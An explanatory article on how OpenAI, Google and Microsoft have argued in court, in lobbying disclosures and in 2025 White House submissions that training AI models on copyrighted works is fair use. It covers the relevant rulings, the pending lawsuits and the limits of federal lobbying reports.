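# How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied for fair use of copyrighted training data

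## Fair use and the dispute over AI training

In United States copyright law, fair use lets people copy protected works without permission in some circumstances. Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act, and judges apply it case by case by weighing four factors. Courts have applied it to home video recorders and internet search engines. They have not settled whether it also covers training AI models, and billions of dollars could depend on the answer.

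OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (the maker of Gemini) and Microsoft (OpenAI's long-standing partner, which built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models) argue that fair use allows developers to copy works for training without permission. They have made this argument in court, in lobbying the federal government, and in submissions to the White House in 2025. Many rights holders (authors, news organisations, record labels, film studios and others who own copyrights) disagree.

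### Three stages of copying

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. A developer must first copy the text, and it makes more copies as it cleans the text and feeds it through the model. OpenAI says in a court brief, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that it used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's public index of billions of web pages, and built further datasets from other sites. Raw web pages consist largely of code, so OpenAI ran scripts that extracted the usable prose and left out the rest, sometimes including the byline or copyright notice.

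Courts treat three stages of this process differently, and a developer can win on one and lose on another.

Acquisition is the stage at which the developer obtains the works, whether by buying them, licensing them, scraping them from the open web or downloading them from a pirate site. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports the publishers' claim that OpenAI obtained one collection of more than 1.8 million New York Times articles under a licence that allowed only non-commercial language research and education.

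Training comes next, and most of the argument about fair use concerns it. The copies stay inside the company, and no customer reads them.

A system's outputs, the answers it gives users, can infringe copyright if they reproduce enough of a work's protected wording. Repeating facts does not infringe, because copyright does not cover them. Many chatbots now also fetch live web pages while composing an answer, which involves new copying after training has ended. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the New York court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

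### The four factors and a newspaper's archive

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied roughly its whole archive to train a chatbot. Its claim now covers 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024.

**The purpose and character of the use.** Under this factor, judges ask whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. The developer's strongest argument is that the newspaper wrote its articles for people to read, while training uses them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. The newspaper can answer that the judge should focus on the finished chatbot rather than the training, because people ask it for news they used to get from a newspaper.

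**The nature of the work.** Copyright protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing, which favours the developer. OpenAI's brief picks out examples from the archives with very little creative expression, such as a set of sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. But the archives also hold reviews, columns and long features, where much of the value lies in the prose. This factor seldom decides a case.

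**The amount copied.** The newspaper argues that the developer copied everything. The developer replies that training needs whole texts and that the relevant measure is how much of them reaches the public. A strong precedent for the developer is *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 Google Books case, in which the federal appeals court for New York allowed Google to scan entire books and show short snippets. OpenAI also says its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles. Experts for the Times and two other publisher groups used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to reproduce articles. By OpenAI's account, they got partial text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and an average of under 4.4 percent of each of those. These rates are low, but the archive is so large that 2.6 percent of the Times's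 articles would be more than 150,000.

The newspaper's strongest point about the effect on the market is that developers already pay for news. The Times licenses its work to one AI company while suing three others, so copying without payment costs it a fee it could have charged. The developer can reply that this reasoning is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitled it to one, which is the question in dispute.

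The evidence on lost readers is harder to judge. OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who found that taking up ChatGPT did not make people visit the publishers' sites less. OpenAI also points out that two-thirds of the Times articles at issue appeared before 1981, and that old news hardly competes with today's. The publishers cite Microsoft's own records, which they say show that readers click through to their sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search. Those figures are redacted in the public version, so outsiders cannot compare them with OpenAI's evidence. The publishers also argue that they need not prove harm, because fair use is a defence and the companies must therefore prove there was none.

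### What the courts have decided

The earliest US ruling on fair use and AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which were free to use. To teach its system which passages answered which questions, Ross used about 25,000 memos from a contractor. The contractor's writers had drawn many of the memos' questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points that its editors write. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued.

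On 11 February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the federal district court in Delaware, held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. Englund and Marino (2025), in *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, report that the purpose of the use and its effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the work and the amount copied favoured Ross. The market harm Bibas found included harm to a potential market for legal AI training data.

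The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were original enough to protect and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross argued that it had only trained on the headnotes and never showed them to users. The court replied that training was an intermediate step towards a rival product, and called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

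That reasoning resembles the newspaper's argument about purpose, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reach almost immediately. But the reasoning has clear limits. Ross's system was not generative and only returned existing passages. A general chatbot also does many things that no newspaper does, so a judge would have to decide how much the two purposes overlap. Third Circuit decisions also do not bind the courts in New York and California, where OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are defendants.

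Developers did better in California. In June 2025, two federal judges in the state's Northern District ruled, days apart, that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them, though they agreed on little else.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was "quintessentially transformative". But Anthropic had also built a permanent central library partly from books on pirate sites, and Alsup analysed that library separately from the training. He found that every factor weighed against fair use for the pirated copies, and he sent that claim to trial. After he certified a class of authors, which let them sue as a group, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, an estimated $3,000 per book according to *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Final approval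 was still pending in January 2026 and came in July, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). The settlement covers how Anthropic acquired and kept the books, since Alsup had already held the training lawful.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, decided on 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, to train its Llama models. Chhabria saw the downloading as a step towards a highly transformative purpose and did not think the source of the books changed the result. Baker Botts' *Out of the Shadow Library*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the decision left open the plaintiffs' claim that Meta had distributed their books when it downloaded files by torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders may also pass files on to others.

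Meta won largely because the plaintiffs brought no adequate evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria identified a theory that better-prepared plaintiffs might use, now known as market dilution, in which a model produces so many new works that they depress sales of the originals even if none of them copies an original. Under the usual view, the harm that counts comes from a copy replacing the original. Alsup had rejected much the same argument in *Bartz*, holding that copyright law does not recognise competition from new, non-infringing works as a harm. The disagreement matters because a developer can train its model not to repeat articles but cannot easily stop it from competing with the people who wrote them, since the product is meant to write new text.

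The publishers in the New York case have taken up Chhabria's theory. They calculate that a million news-style articles of 500 words each would cost about $6,800 to generate at OpenAI's published prices, and they quote Chhabria's suggestion that news may be more exposed to this kind of competition than other writing. The calculation shows that flooding the market would be cheap, but not that readers or advertisers have left the Times for such articles. The theory failed in *Kadrey* for lack of evidence about actual sales.

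### The Copyright Office's report

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had backed market dilution a month before *Kadrey* in a "prepublication" report on AI training. It issued the report in May 2025, shortly before the Trump administration tried to remove the Office's head. The Office gave no single answer for all training. It concluded that training will often be transformative, but less so when the model produces work much like the originals or serves the same market. The nature of the work counts against developers who copy expressive or unpublished material. Copying whole works may also count against them, though less if the purpose is transformative and effective safeguards keep protected text out of the outputs.

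At one end of the Office's range, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, fair use may protect non-commercial research that does not let anyone reproduce the works. At the other, a developer is unlikely to qualify if it copies expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted content that competes with them, especially where it could reasonably have bought a licence. The Office saw voluntary licensing markets developing and suggested considering collective arrangements if gaps remained.

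The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory", and its views do not bind judges. The Justice Department has since urged the New York court to reject the theory.

### What the three companies stand to lose

OpenAI and Microsoft face the larger immediate threat. *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (No. 25-md-3143) gathers lawsuits by authors and news organisations before Judge Sidney Stein in the federal district court in Manhattan. All three stages of copying are at issue. Smith's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* reports that in October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs. Stein also let them pursue claims that OpenAI had downloaded pirated books. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, accuses the two companies of pirating books, training on them and trading them with each other. Even if training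 is fair use, the piracy claims could survive, as similar claims did against Anthropic.

The news publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, and OpenAI says the publishers' own experts contend that 6.3 million of these went into training. The publishers want damages for each article rather than for each issue of a newspaper. Copyright law ordinarily sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, so liability for 6.3 million articles counted separately would start at about $4.7 billion. Counting by issue would make the sum far smaller. For now, the publishers also seek judgment against Microsoft alone over Copilot's outputs and its fetching of live pages, because they consider those issues not ready for judgment against OpenAI until Stein resolves a motion for sanctions.

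On 4 September 2026, both companies and the publishers asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the essential facts are undisputed. The authors filed their own motion the same day. The news organisations opposed the companies' motions in October, and the last replies were due on 6 November. Rijo reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling. In March, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these lawsuits, had written in *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026) that such a late timetable made a decision in 2026 less likely.

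Google's case, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (No. 23-cv-03440), is before Judge Eumi Lee in the California district where other judges decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though neither decision binds her. How much Google could lose depends heavily on whether she lets the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a class, a step that came before Anthropic's settlement. As of March 2026 the court's calendar allowed for summary judgment hearings until 11 September. The plaintiffs had asked to move the hearing to 10 March 2027, or to 90 days after a decision on the class if that came sooner.

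## What the lobbying filings disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report on their federal lobbying every quarter, on a form called the LD-2. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all list copyright as a subject in their reports. The reports reveal much less about what the companies want. The words "fair use" do not appear in OpenAI's or Google's report for the last quarter of 2025, or in Microsoft's for the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

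### What a company has to report

The Act, in Title 2 of the U.S. Code, defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays to make more than one "lobbying contact" and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written message to certain officials, on a client's behalf, about legislation, regulation or government policy. These officials include members of Congress, their staff, and everyone in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

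The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, explains what companies report on the form. A company gives one figure for its total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and picks codes for the general areas it lobbied on, such as CPT for copyright, patents and trademarks. Under each code, it describes the specific issues, marks which chambers of Congress and which agencies its lobbyists contacted, and names the lobbyists.

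The company does not have to state what position it took or how much it spent on each issue. It also does not have to specify which government bodies it lobbied on which subjects. If it lists four subjects and three bodies under one code, a reader cannot tell which subjects it raised with each body.

The guidance says the descriptions must tell the public what the specific issues were without the help of any other document. An older Senate guide from 2008, *Who must register and when?*, told filers to "BE SPECIFIC" and warned that restating the general code was not enough. But the Secretary and the Clerk cannot enforce the Act, which is the job of the US Attorney for the District of Columbia.

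The comments that the companies sent to OSTP in March 2025 on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan were not lobbying contacts. The Act exempts a reply to a Federal Register notice if it goes to the official designated in the notice, and it separately exempts written comments in a public proceeding. The comments alone therefore did not require the companies to list OSTP as a body they had contacted. They contain some of the fullest statements of the companies' position, which a search of only the LD-2s would miss.

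Companies may still have to report the cost of writing such comments. Under the guidance, an exempt communication becomes reportable lobbying activity if it supports lobbying contacts, such as meetings with White House staff. This would apply if a company also prepared the text for use in those meetings.

### How the companies describe their copyright lobbying

OpenAI reported spending $890,000 on lobbying from October to December 2025. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter contains only the description "Artificial intelligence, copyright" under the copyright code. OpenAI listed the House and the Senate as the bodies contacted and named two lobbyists, Meghan Dorn and Matt Rimkunas.

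OpenAI listed copyright again under the code for the computer industry, after artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, and cybersecurity. Under that code, it named four lobbyists and listed the White House Office as well as the House and Senate. The lobbyists may have discussed copyright with White House staff, or they may have talked only about data centres or cybersecurity.

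OpenAI did not name a bill under any issue code. Its description of its copyright lobbying does little more than repeat the code, contrary to the instructions in the 2008 guide. The phrase "artificial intelligence" narrows the subject a little, but it could cover training, the copyright status of AI-generated works, or imitations of performers' voices. OpenAI has argued publicly that training is fair use, and its lobbyists probably took the same position if they discussed training with Congress, but the LD-2 does not establish that they did.

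Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter gives more detail. Under the copyright code, it lists "Generative AI and copyright", enforcement, liability for material that users upload, and six bills. One of the bills is the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, which would require developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used for training. This is the closest any of these reports comes to the subject of training data, but it does not show whether Google supported or opposed the bill. Google named five lobbyists on copyright. It reported contacts with only the House and the Senate under this code and every other.

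Microsoft's wording is weaker evidence of lobbying on AI training. Under the copyright code, Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June 2025 lists "Software copyright and related policy issues", a matching entry for software patents, and three bills on patents and counterfeit goods. "Software copyright" most naturally means the protection of computer programs, which Microsoft has sold for decades. "Related policy issues" could include AI training or almost anything else. Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 keeps the phrase and adds the NO FAKES Act, on digital replicas of people, and the AI Ready Data Act. Neither report mentions AI training under any code.

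Microsoft reported much wider contact with the executive branch. Its copyright entry for spring 2025 lists both chambers of Congress, the Copyright Office, the Justice Department, the Executive Office of the President and several other bodies. It listed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) under other codes, including the computer industry code, where AI is one of more than 30 issues. Microsoft's lobbyists were therefore in touch with OSTP that quarter, between the White House consultation and the publication of the AI Action Plan in July, but nothing in the report connects those contacts with copyright.

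Filers also seem to carry over some wording from one quarter to the next. In 2026 Microsoft still listed the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. Google's late-2025 report lists a copyright bill dated 2024. An entry may therefore reveal little about what lobbyists discussed in a particular quarter.

In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the filings and counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Of those 3,570, 63 worked for Microsoft. They warn that searching for particular phrases produces an undercount, because filers often use broader terms. A search for "fair use" would likewise miss all four reports described here.

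### How much they spend

A company's spending total covers every subject it lobbied on. Google's includes undersea cables and the opioid crisis, and Microsoft's includes a high-speed railway in the Pacific Northwest. Each total is therefore an upper limit on what the company spent on copyright, and the true amount could be far lower.

OpenAI reported spending $560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, when the companies sent their comments to OSTP, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Its reported spending had roughly doubled by the spring of 2026. The table gives the companies' own totals for the first half of that year.

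| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.22 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | about $2.3 million | $2.69 million | about $5 million |

The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The half-year figures come from the Financial Times, as summarised in Digi.no's Norwegian news item *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Microsoft's first-quarter figure is its half-year figure minus its second-quarter figure, so it is approximate.

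OpenAI's lobbying spending rose sharply, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. OpenAI also lobbied on cybersecurity, privacy and computing infrastructure in the spring of 2026, when the government delayed the release of the company's latest model, so the increase cannot be attributed to copyright alone.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, the most of any Big Tech company. Google and Microsoft therefore each spent less. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the news division of the government watchdog POGO.

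POGO's total is not comparable with the figures in the table. If spending rose 23 percent to $7.5 million, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million that quarter, and that Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, which spent just under $2 million. The companies' own reports therefore added up to less than $5.2 million. POGO most likely added the reports of outside lobbying firms. A company's own total should already include what it pays such firms, so adding their reports can count the same money twice.

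Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a still broader total of $20 million for the first quarter of 2026, which covers 11 companies and their trade associations. The companies' own totals may not be strictly comparable either, because the Act lets them choose between accounting methods. A company that uses the tax-law method must include spending on lobbying state officials and on campaigns aimed at the public.

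### Google's lobbying subsidiary

A company that has registered must normally report the cost of lobbying by all its employees. If a chief executive flies to Washington to meet senators, the company counts the airfare and a share of the executive's pay, even if the executive lobbies too rarely to qualify as a lobbyist.

Google's lobbying reports have not included the cost of its executives' lobbying since 2020, according to *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*, which the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project published in August 2025. Early in 2020 Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC. Google reasoned that the main company no longer had to register because nobody who remained there spent 20 percent of their time on lobbying. The subsidiary files the reports instead, and it leaves out the executives because they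 do not work for it.

Google's reported spending fell from $21.2 million in 2018 to $11.8 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020, then rose to $12.3 million in 2024. Google had also dropped 12 outside lobbying firms, but had paid them only $1.8 million in 2018. When the subsidiary took over, the quarterly total fell from $2.74 million to $1.8 million. Google would not tell the watchdog how much executive lobbying it had left out.

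The watchdog calculated that a single week of lobbying by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have added at least $4.3 million to the company's lobbying total in 2022, when his pay, including stock awards, came to nearly $226 million. That is more than Google reported for either of the first two quarters of 2026. The example is hypothetical and depends on one very large pay package.

William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited the American Bar Association's lobbying manual, called the arrangement "just a shell game that the Act doesn't permit". He argues that the subsidiary lobbies for Google rather than for itself, and should file reports that cover both. Google replied that the change was technical, matched how other companies report, and fully complied with the law. It attributed the fall in spending partly to the pandemic and a reorganisation of its government affairs team.

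The comparison with other companies is doubtful. The watchdog looked at several that had moved their lobbying to similar subsidiaries and found no significant drop in reported spending. It is harder to say whether the arrangement is legal. The Act defines a client as the party on whose behalf the lobbyists work, which supports Luneburg, but Google can point out that its executives are not the subsidiary's employees.

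Executives' conversations are hard to trace at other companies too. Under the guidance, companies should list only the issues their lobbyists worked on, and should not name staff who don't meet the definition of a lobbyist. Suppose Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for fair use at a White House meeting but did not otherwise lobby enough to meet that definition. OpenAI would have to include the cost in its lobbying total, but would not have to disclose that he had raised the subject.

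### Lobbying through AI Progress and CCIA

Companies also lobby through coalitions and trade associations. When such a group hires lobbyists, the Act treats the group, not its members, as the client. A member must include in its own lobbying total the part of its dues that the group spends on lobbying, but does not have to list it separately. The group generally has to name a member as an affiliate only if the member contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and helps direct it.

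One such coalition, AI Progress, is a non-profit that campaigns specifically on copyright and AI. Its comments to OSTP dated 14 March 2025 list OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Midjourney (AI Progress, 2025).

AI Progress also works with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In August 2026, the two groups and NetChoice, a technology trade association, filed a joint brief in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a case in the federal district court in northern California. They asked the court to confirm that training generative models on copyrighted material is fair use, according to *CCIA Files Joint Amicus Brief in AI Training Lawsuit* (Jones, 2026). Court briefs do not appear in LD-2s because judges are not among the officials the Act covers.

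On its website, AI Progress cites a CCIA report to argue that industries relying on fair use make up about 18 percent of the US economy. That figure covers far more than AI, so it does not measure the value of free access to training data. AI Progress also says on the site that courts have ruled training transformative. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did, but the Third Circuit has since found little transformative about Ross's training.

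In its comments to OSTP, the coalition took a position that does not appear in the LD-2s, urging policymakers to "affirm that it is a protected fair use to train on publicly available works". AI Progress repeated the developers' argument that training only extracts patterns from works. To support this, it cited the Google Books decision and two rulings that allowed companies to copy software code: a 1992 ruling about making games for an existing console, and the Supreme Court's 2021 decision for Google against Oracle, about reusing code in a new platform. None of those cases involved a system that generates new writing, images or music. AI Progress did not mention Judge Bibas's ruling against Ross, issued a month earlier.

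AI Progress asked policymakers to recognise training as fair use "as a matter of law". The coalition presented this as a defence of existing law, but it went further, because courts decide fair use case by case.

AI Progress also opposed two measures that rights holders might prefer. The first was a statutory licence, which would let developers use works in return for a royalty set under law. AI Progress argued that this would require handling payments for billions of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. That is a serious practical objection to a licence covering the whole web, but it has less force against the licences some developers already buy for large, identifiable collections such as newspaper archives. The second measure was compulsory disclosure of training data, which AI Progress said would give confidential information to foreign competitors. Google is a member of AI Progress,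 so its lobbyists probably opposed the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, though its LD-2 filing does not show this.

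## The March 2025 submissions and the argument about China

AI Progress wrote to OSTP as part of a much larger consultation. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. OSTP invited suggestions through a notice in the Federal Register (2025) and accepted them until 15 March. *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), an article by the law firm Mintz, gives the total known that month. The government later published 10,068 responses, according to *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), a web page from NITRD, the federal office that collected them. The later count is higher even though officials had removed duplicates, so the earlier one was probably provisional.

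OpenAI and Google sent their comments on 13 March. They asked for many things besides copyright, including more electricity for data centres, looser export rules and a federal override of state AI laws. Copyright takes up less than two of the 15 pages in OpenAI's submission and one paragraph in Google's 12-page submission.

### OpenAI's four requests

OpenAI (2025) called its copyright section "Promoting the Freedom to Learn". It told OSTP that it trains its models not to replicate works for the public to consume. It said the models extract patterns, linguistic structures and contextual insights, and use them to make something new "without eroding the commercial value" of the originals. The first claim supports the argument that training is transformative, and the second denies any harm to the market. OpenAI cited no evidence for either. Its later court brief suggests that ChatGPT rarely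 reproduces articles word for word, but that is little evidence of whether the product takes readers or sales from publishers.

OpenAI then cited Europe as an example to avoid. EU law contains text and data mining exceptions, which permit people to copy works to analyse them by computer, but rights holders can opt out of the exception that commercial developers rely on. OpenAI complained that opt-outs make the supply of data unpredictable, especially for new companies with little money. The UK government was considering a similar rule at the time. OpenAI told the White House that the rule would create the same barriers, and it asked the UK for an exception with no opt-out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI woos UK government amid consultation on AI training and copyright*.

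OpenAI asked the US government to:

- shape international discussions of copyright and AI, and try to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American companies;
- assess how much data American companies can get, and whether other countries are restricting it;
- open up more data that the government holds or supports;
- monitor policy debates and lawsuits in the US, and weigh in where "fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

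The request about lawsuits was the most immediately useful to OpenAI, which was already a defendant in several. In September 2026, the Justice Department did weigh in. In its request for government data, OpenAI said such data would matter most if copyright rules tightened. This was a small concession, because it implies that government data could make up for at least some of the loss of copyrighted material.

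None of this required a new statute, although OpenAI had a reason to want one. Earlier in the same document, it listed the US among the democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute". That is hard to reconcile with its copyright section, which calls the American framework "balanced and predictable". OpenAI may not have asked for a statute because asking Congress to legalise training could lead judges to question whether it is legal now.

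Other supporters of fair use were less cautious. Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely (not affiliated with the Authors Guild), thought courts would rule that training is fair use but wanted Congress to write this into the Copyright Act, noting that the Google Books and Oracle disputes had each taken more than ten years. Meta asked for an executive order stating that training on public data is fair use, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

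An executive order might not achieve much. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Matthew Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, also supported fair use but saw no way for the executive branch to undo a court defeat. Only Congress could do that. When the White House asked for views again later in 2025, groups on both sides of the dispute said courts should settle the question, Whitford (2025) reported in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use*.

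### Google's paragraph and Microsoft's request for data

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) names copyright, privacy and patents as three areas of law that can impede access to training data. On copyright, Google praised both fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, and did not mention opt-outs. It said these rules let developers train on publicly available works "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and avoid negotiations with data holders, which it described as often unpredictable, imbalanced and lengthy.

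Google gave no evidence for the claim about rights holders. Its only example was AI that searches scientific papers for insights and new hypotheses, which is very different from a chatbot that answers questions about the news. Google's complaint about negotiations is candid, but most buyers would also prefer not to negotiate.

In a separate passage, Google urged the government to oppose disclosure rules that would force developers to reveal trade secrets. Google did not name the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, but the passage is better evidence of its likely view of the bill than anything in its LD-2.

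Microsoft seems not to have raised copyright in its comment, which was among those the government released on 24 April. PYMNTS groups the company's requests under energy and computing, data, safety and security, and skills. Under data, Microsoft asked for government and other publicly funded data. The same article reports a copyright request from Meta but none from Microsoft. The summary may have missed a passing remark, but copyright was evidently not one of Microsoft's priorities. In May its president, Brad Smith, again asked for more government data for training, in written testimony to the Senate described in Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025).

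AI Progress, a group that included Microsoft, argued for fair use to OSTP on the company's behalf. Microsoft could therefore support the position without including it in its own letter.

### What the companies had said in 2023

OpenAI had already argued that training is fair use under current law in its *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection*, which answered an inquiry that the US Patent and Trademark Office opened in 2019. In autumn 2023 all three companies made the same claim to the Copyright Office, which was preparing its report on AI. Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023) reported more than 9,700 comments. OpenAI followed up with a 30-minute meeting at the Office in May 2024, which it summarised in a letter (OpenAI 2024).

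Microsoft was quiet on copyright in 2025, but it had argued for fair use at length two years earlier with GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns. Microsoft and GitHub (2023) compared a model to a person who learns from books. They argued that a work loses none of its value when someone with legal access analyses it. They said that requiring consent would "chill AI innovation", and that developers could not license enough data even when they knew who owned it. They also warned that licensing would leave AI to a few rich firms, or to developers in countries that had decided training was not infringement.

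That last warning resembles OpenAI's argument about China, but Microsoft and GitHub welcomed the steps that Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel and the EU had taken to clarify that copyright law permits training, rather than presenting those countries as a threat. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI cited the EU's rules as an example of copyright rules that repress innovation. In Canada, Microsoft and GitHub have asked for an express text and data mining exception for works the user has accessed lawfully, so Microsoft seeks legislation where it thinks existing law falls short.

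Google and OpenAI also focused on law and innovation in 2023, judging by the summary in The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*. Google wanted courts to apply existing principles case by case and warned against premature legislation. OpenAI also urged caution about new rules. Both pointed to tools that let websites block their training crawlers, and Microsoft said that developers generally respected such signals though the law didn't require them to.

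The companies were therefore offering a voluntary version of the opt-out that OpenAI criticised in EU law. The practical difference is that a company can narrow or withdraw a voluntary scheme. As The Decoder noted, blocking a crawler also had no effect on models the companies had already trained.

In March 2025 OpenAI made a new argument to the White House, which wanted "global AI dominance". OpenAI said that applying fair use to AI was "a matter of national security", and it cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had recently released a model called R1, as a sign that the American lead was narrow.

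### The argument that America would lose to China

OpenAI's argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese developers will have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted works.
2. Without fair use, American developers will not.
3. Therefore "the race for AI is effectively over", and America loses.

For the conclusion to follow from those two premises, OpenAI must also assume that American companies could not get the data in some other way and that lacking it would decide the race. It defended neither assumption in its submission.

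Google did not use this argument. It warned in general terms that America's lead "is not assured", but mentioned China only when discussing patents, saying that the number of US patents granted to Chinese holders had grown by more than 30 percent in a year. AI Progress made an argument closer to OpenAI's. It told OSTP that limits on training data would help other nations take the lead, and that China was considering copyright rules with no restrictions on training.

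Chinese law formally restricts the data that AI developers can train on. China's interim rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to train on data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI image service to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court declined to order the removal of training material because the service had not trained the model itself, so the ruling left the legality of training open. The coalition's statement that China was "considering" looser rules also implies that China had not yet adopted them.

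OpenAI can reply that China's behavior is what matters, and that the Chinese government will not let copyright hold back an industry it supports. Sag agrees, and expects that if the Chinese Communist Party came to see copyright as an obstacle, the law would change almost at once, probably retroactively. His forecast is believable, and a rule that the government can drop whenever it likes gives foreign authors little protection. The word "unfettered" exaggerates the legal position but is probably closer to what happens in practice.

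A US court cannot stop a company in China from copying American books. OpenAI made this point, writing that China probably already has access to all the same data. On this view, a ruling against fair use would burden American companies and do little for authors.

The first half of that argument is right, but the second half ignores the money authors could still collect from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose products American publishers say are taking their readers. The same reasoning would also apply to American patents and trade secrets, which Chinese companies may ignore as well. OpenAI would not want it taken that far, since elsewhere in its submission it complains of such violations and asks the government to protect its own intellectual property against theft.

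**The cost of licences.** Without fair use, American companies could still train on government records, works whose copyright has expired, and anything they paid for. Microsoft could afford to pay for a lot. *Winning the AI race* (2025) puts the company's capital spending on AI infrastructure at more than $80 billion for that fiscal year. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, the largest payment so far in these disputes, is less than 2 percent of that.

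The comparison is rough because the settlement did not include a licence for future training. At the settlement's rate of $3,000 a book, ten million books would cost $30 billion, a serious expense even for Microsoft.

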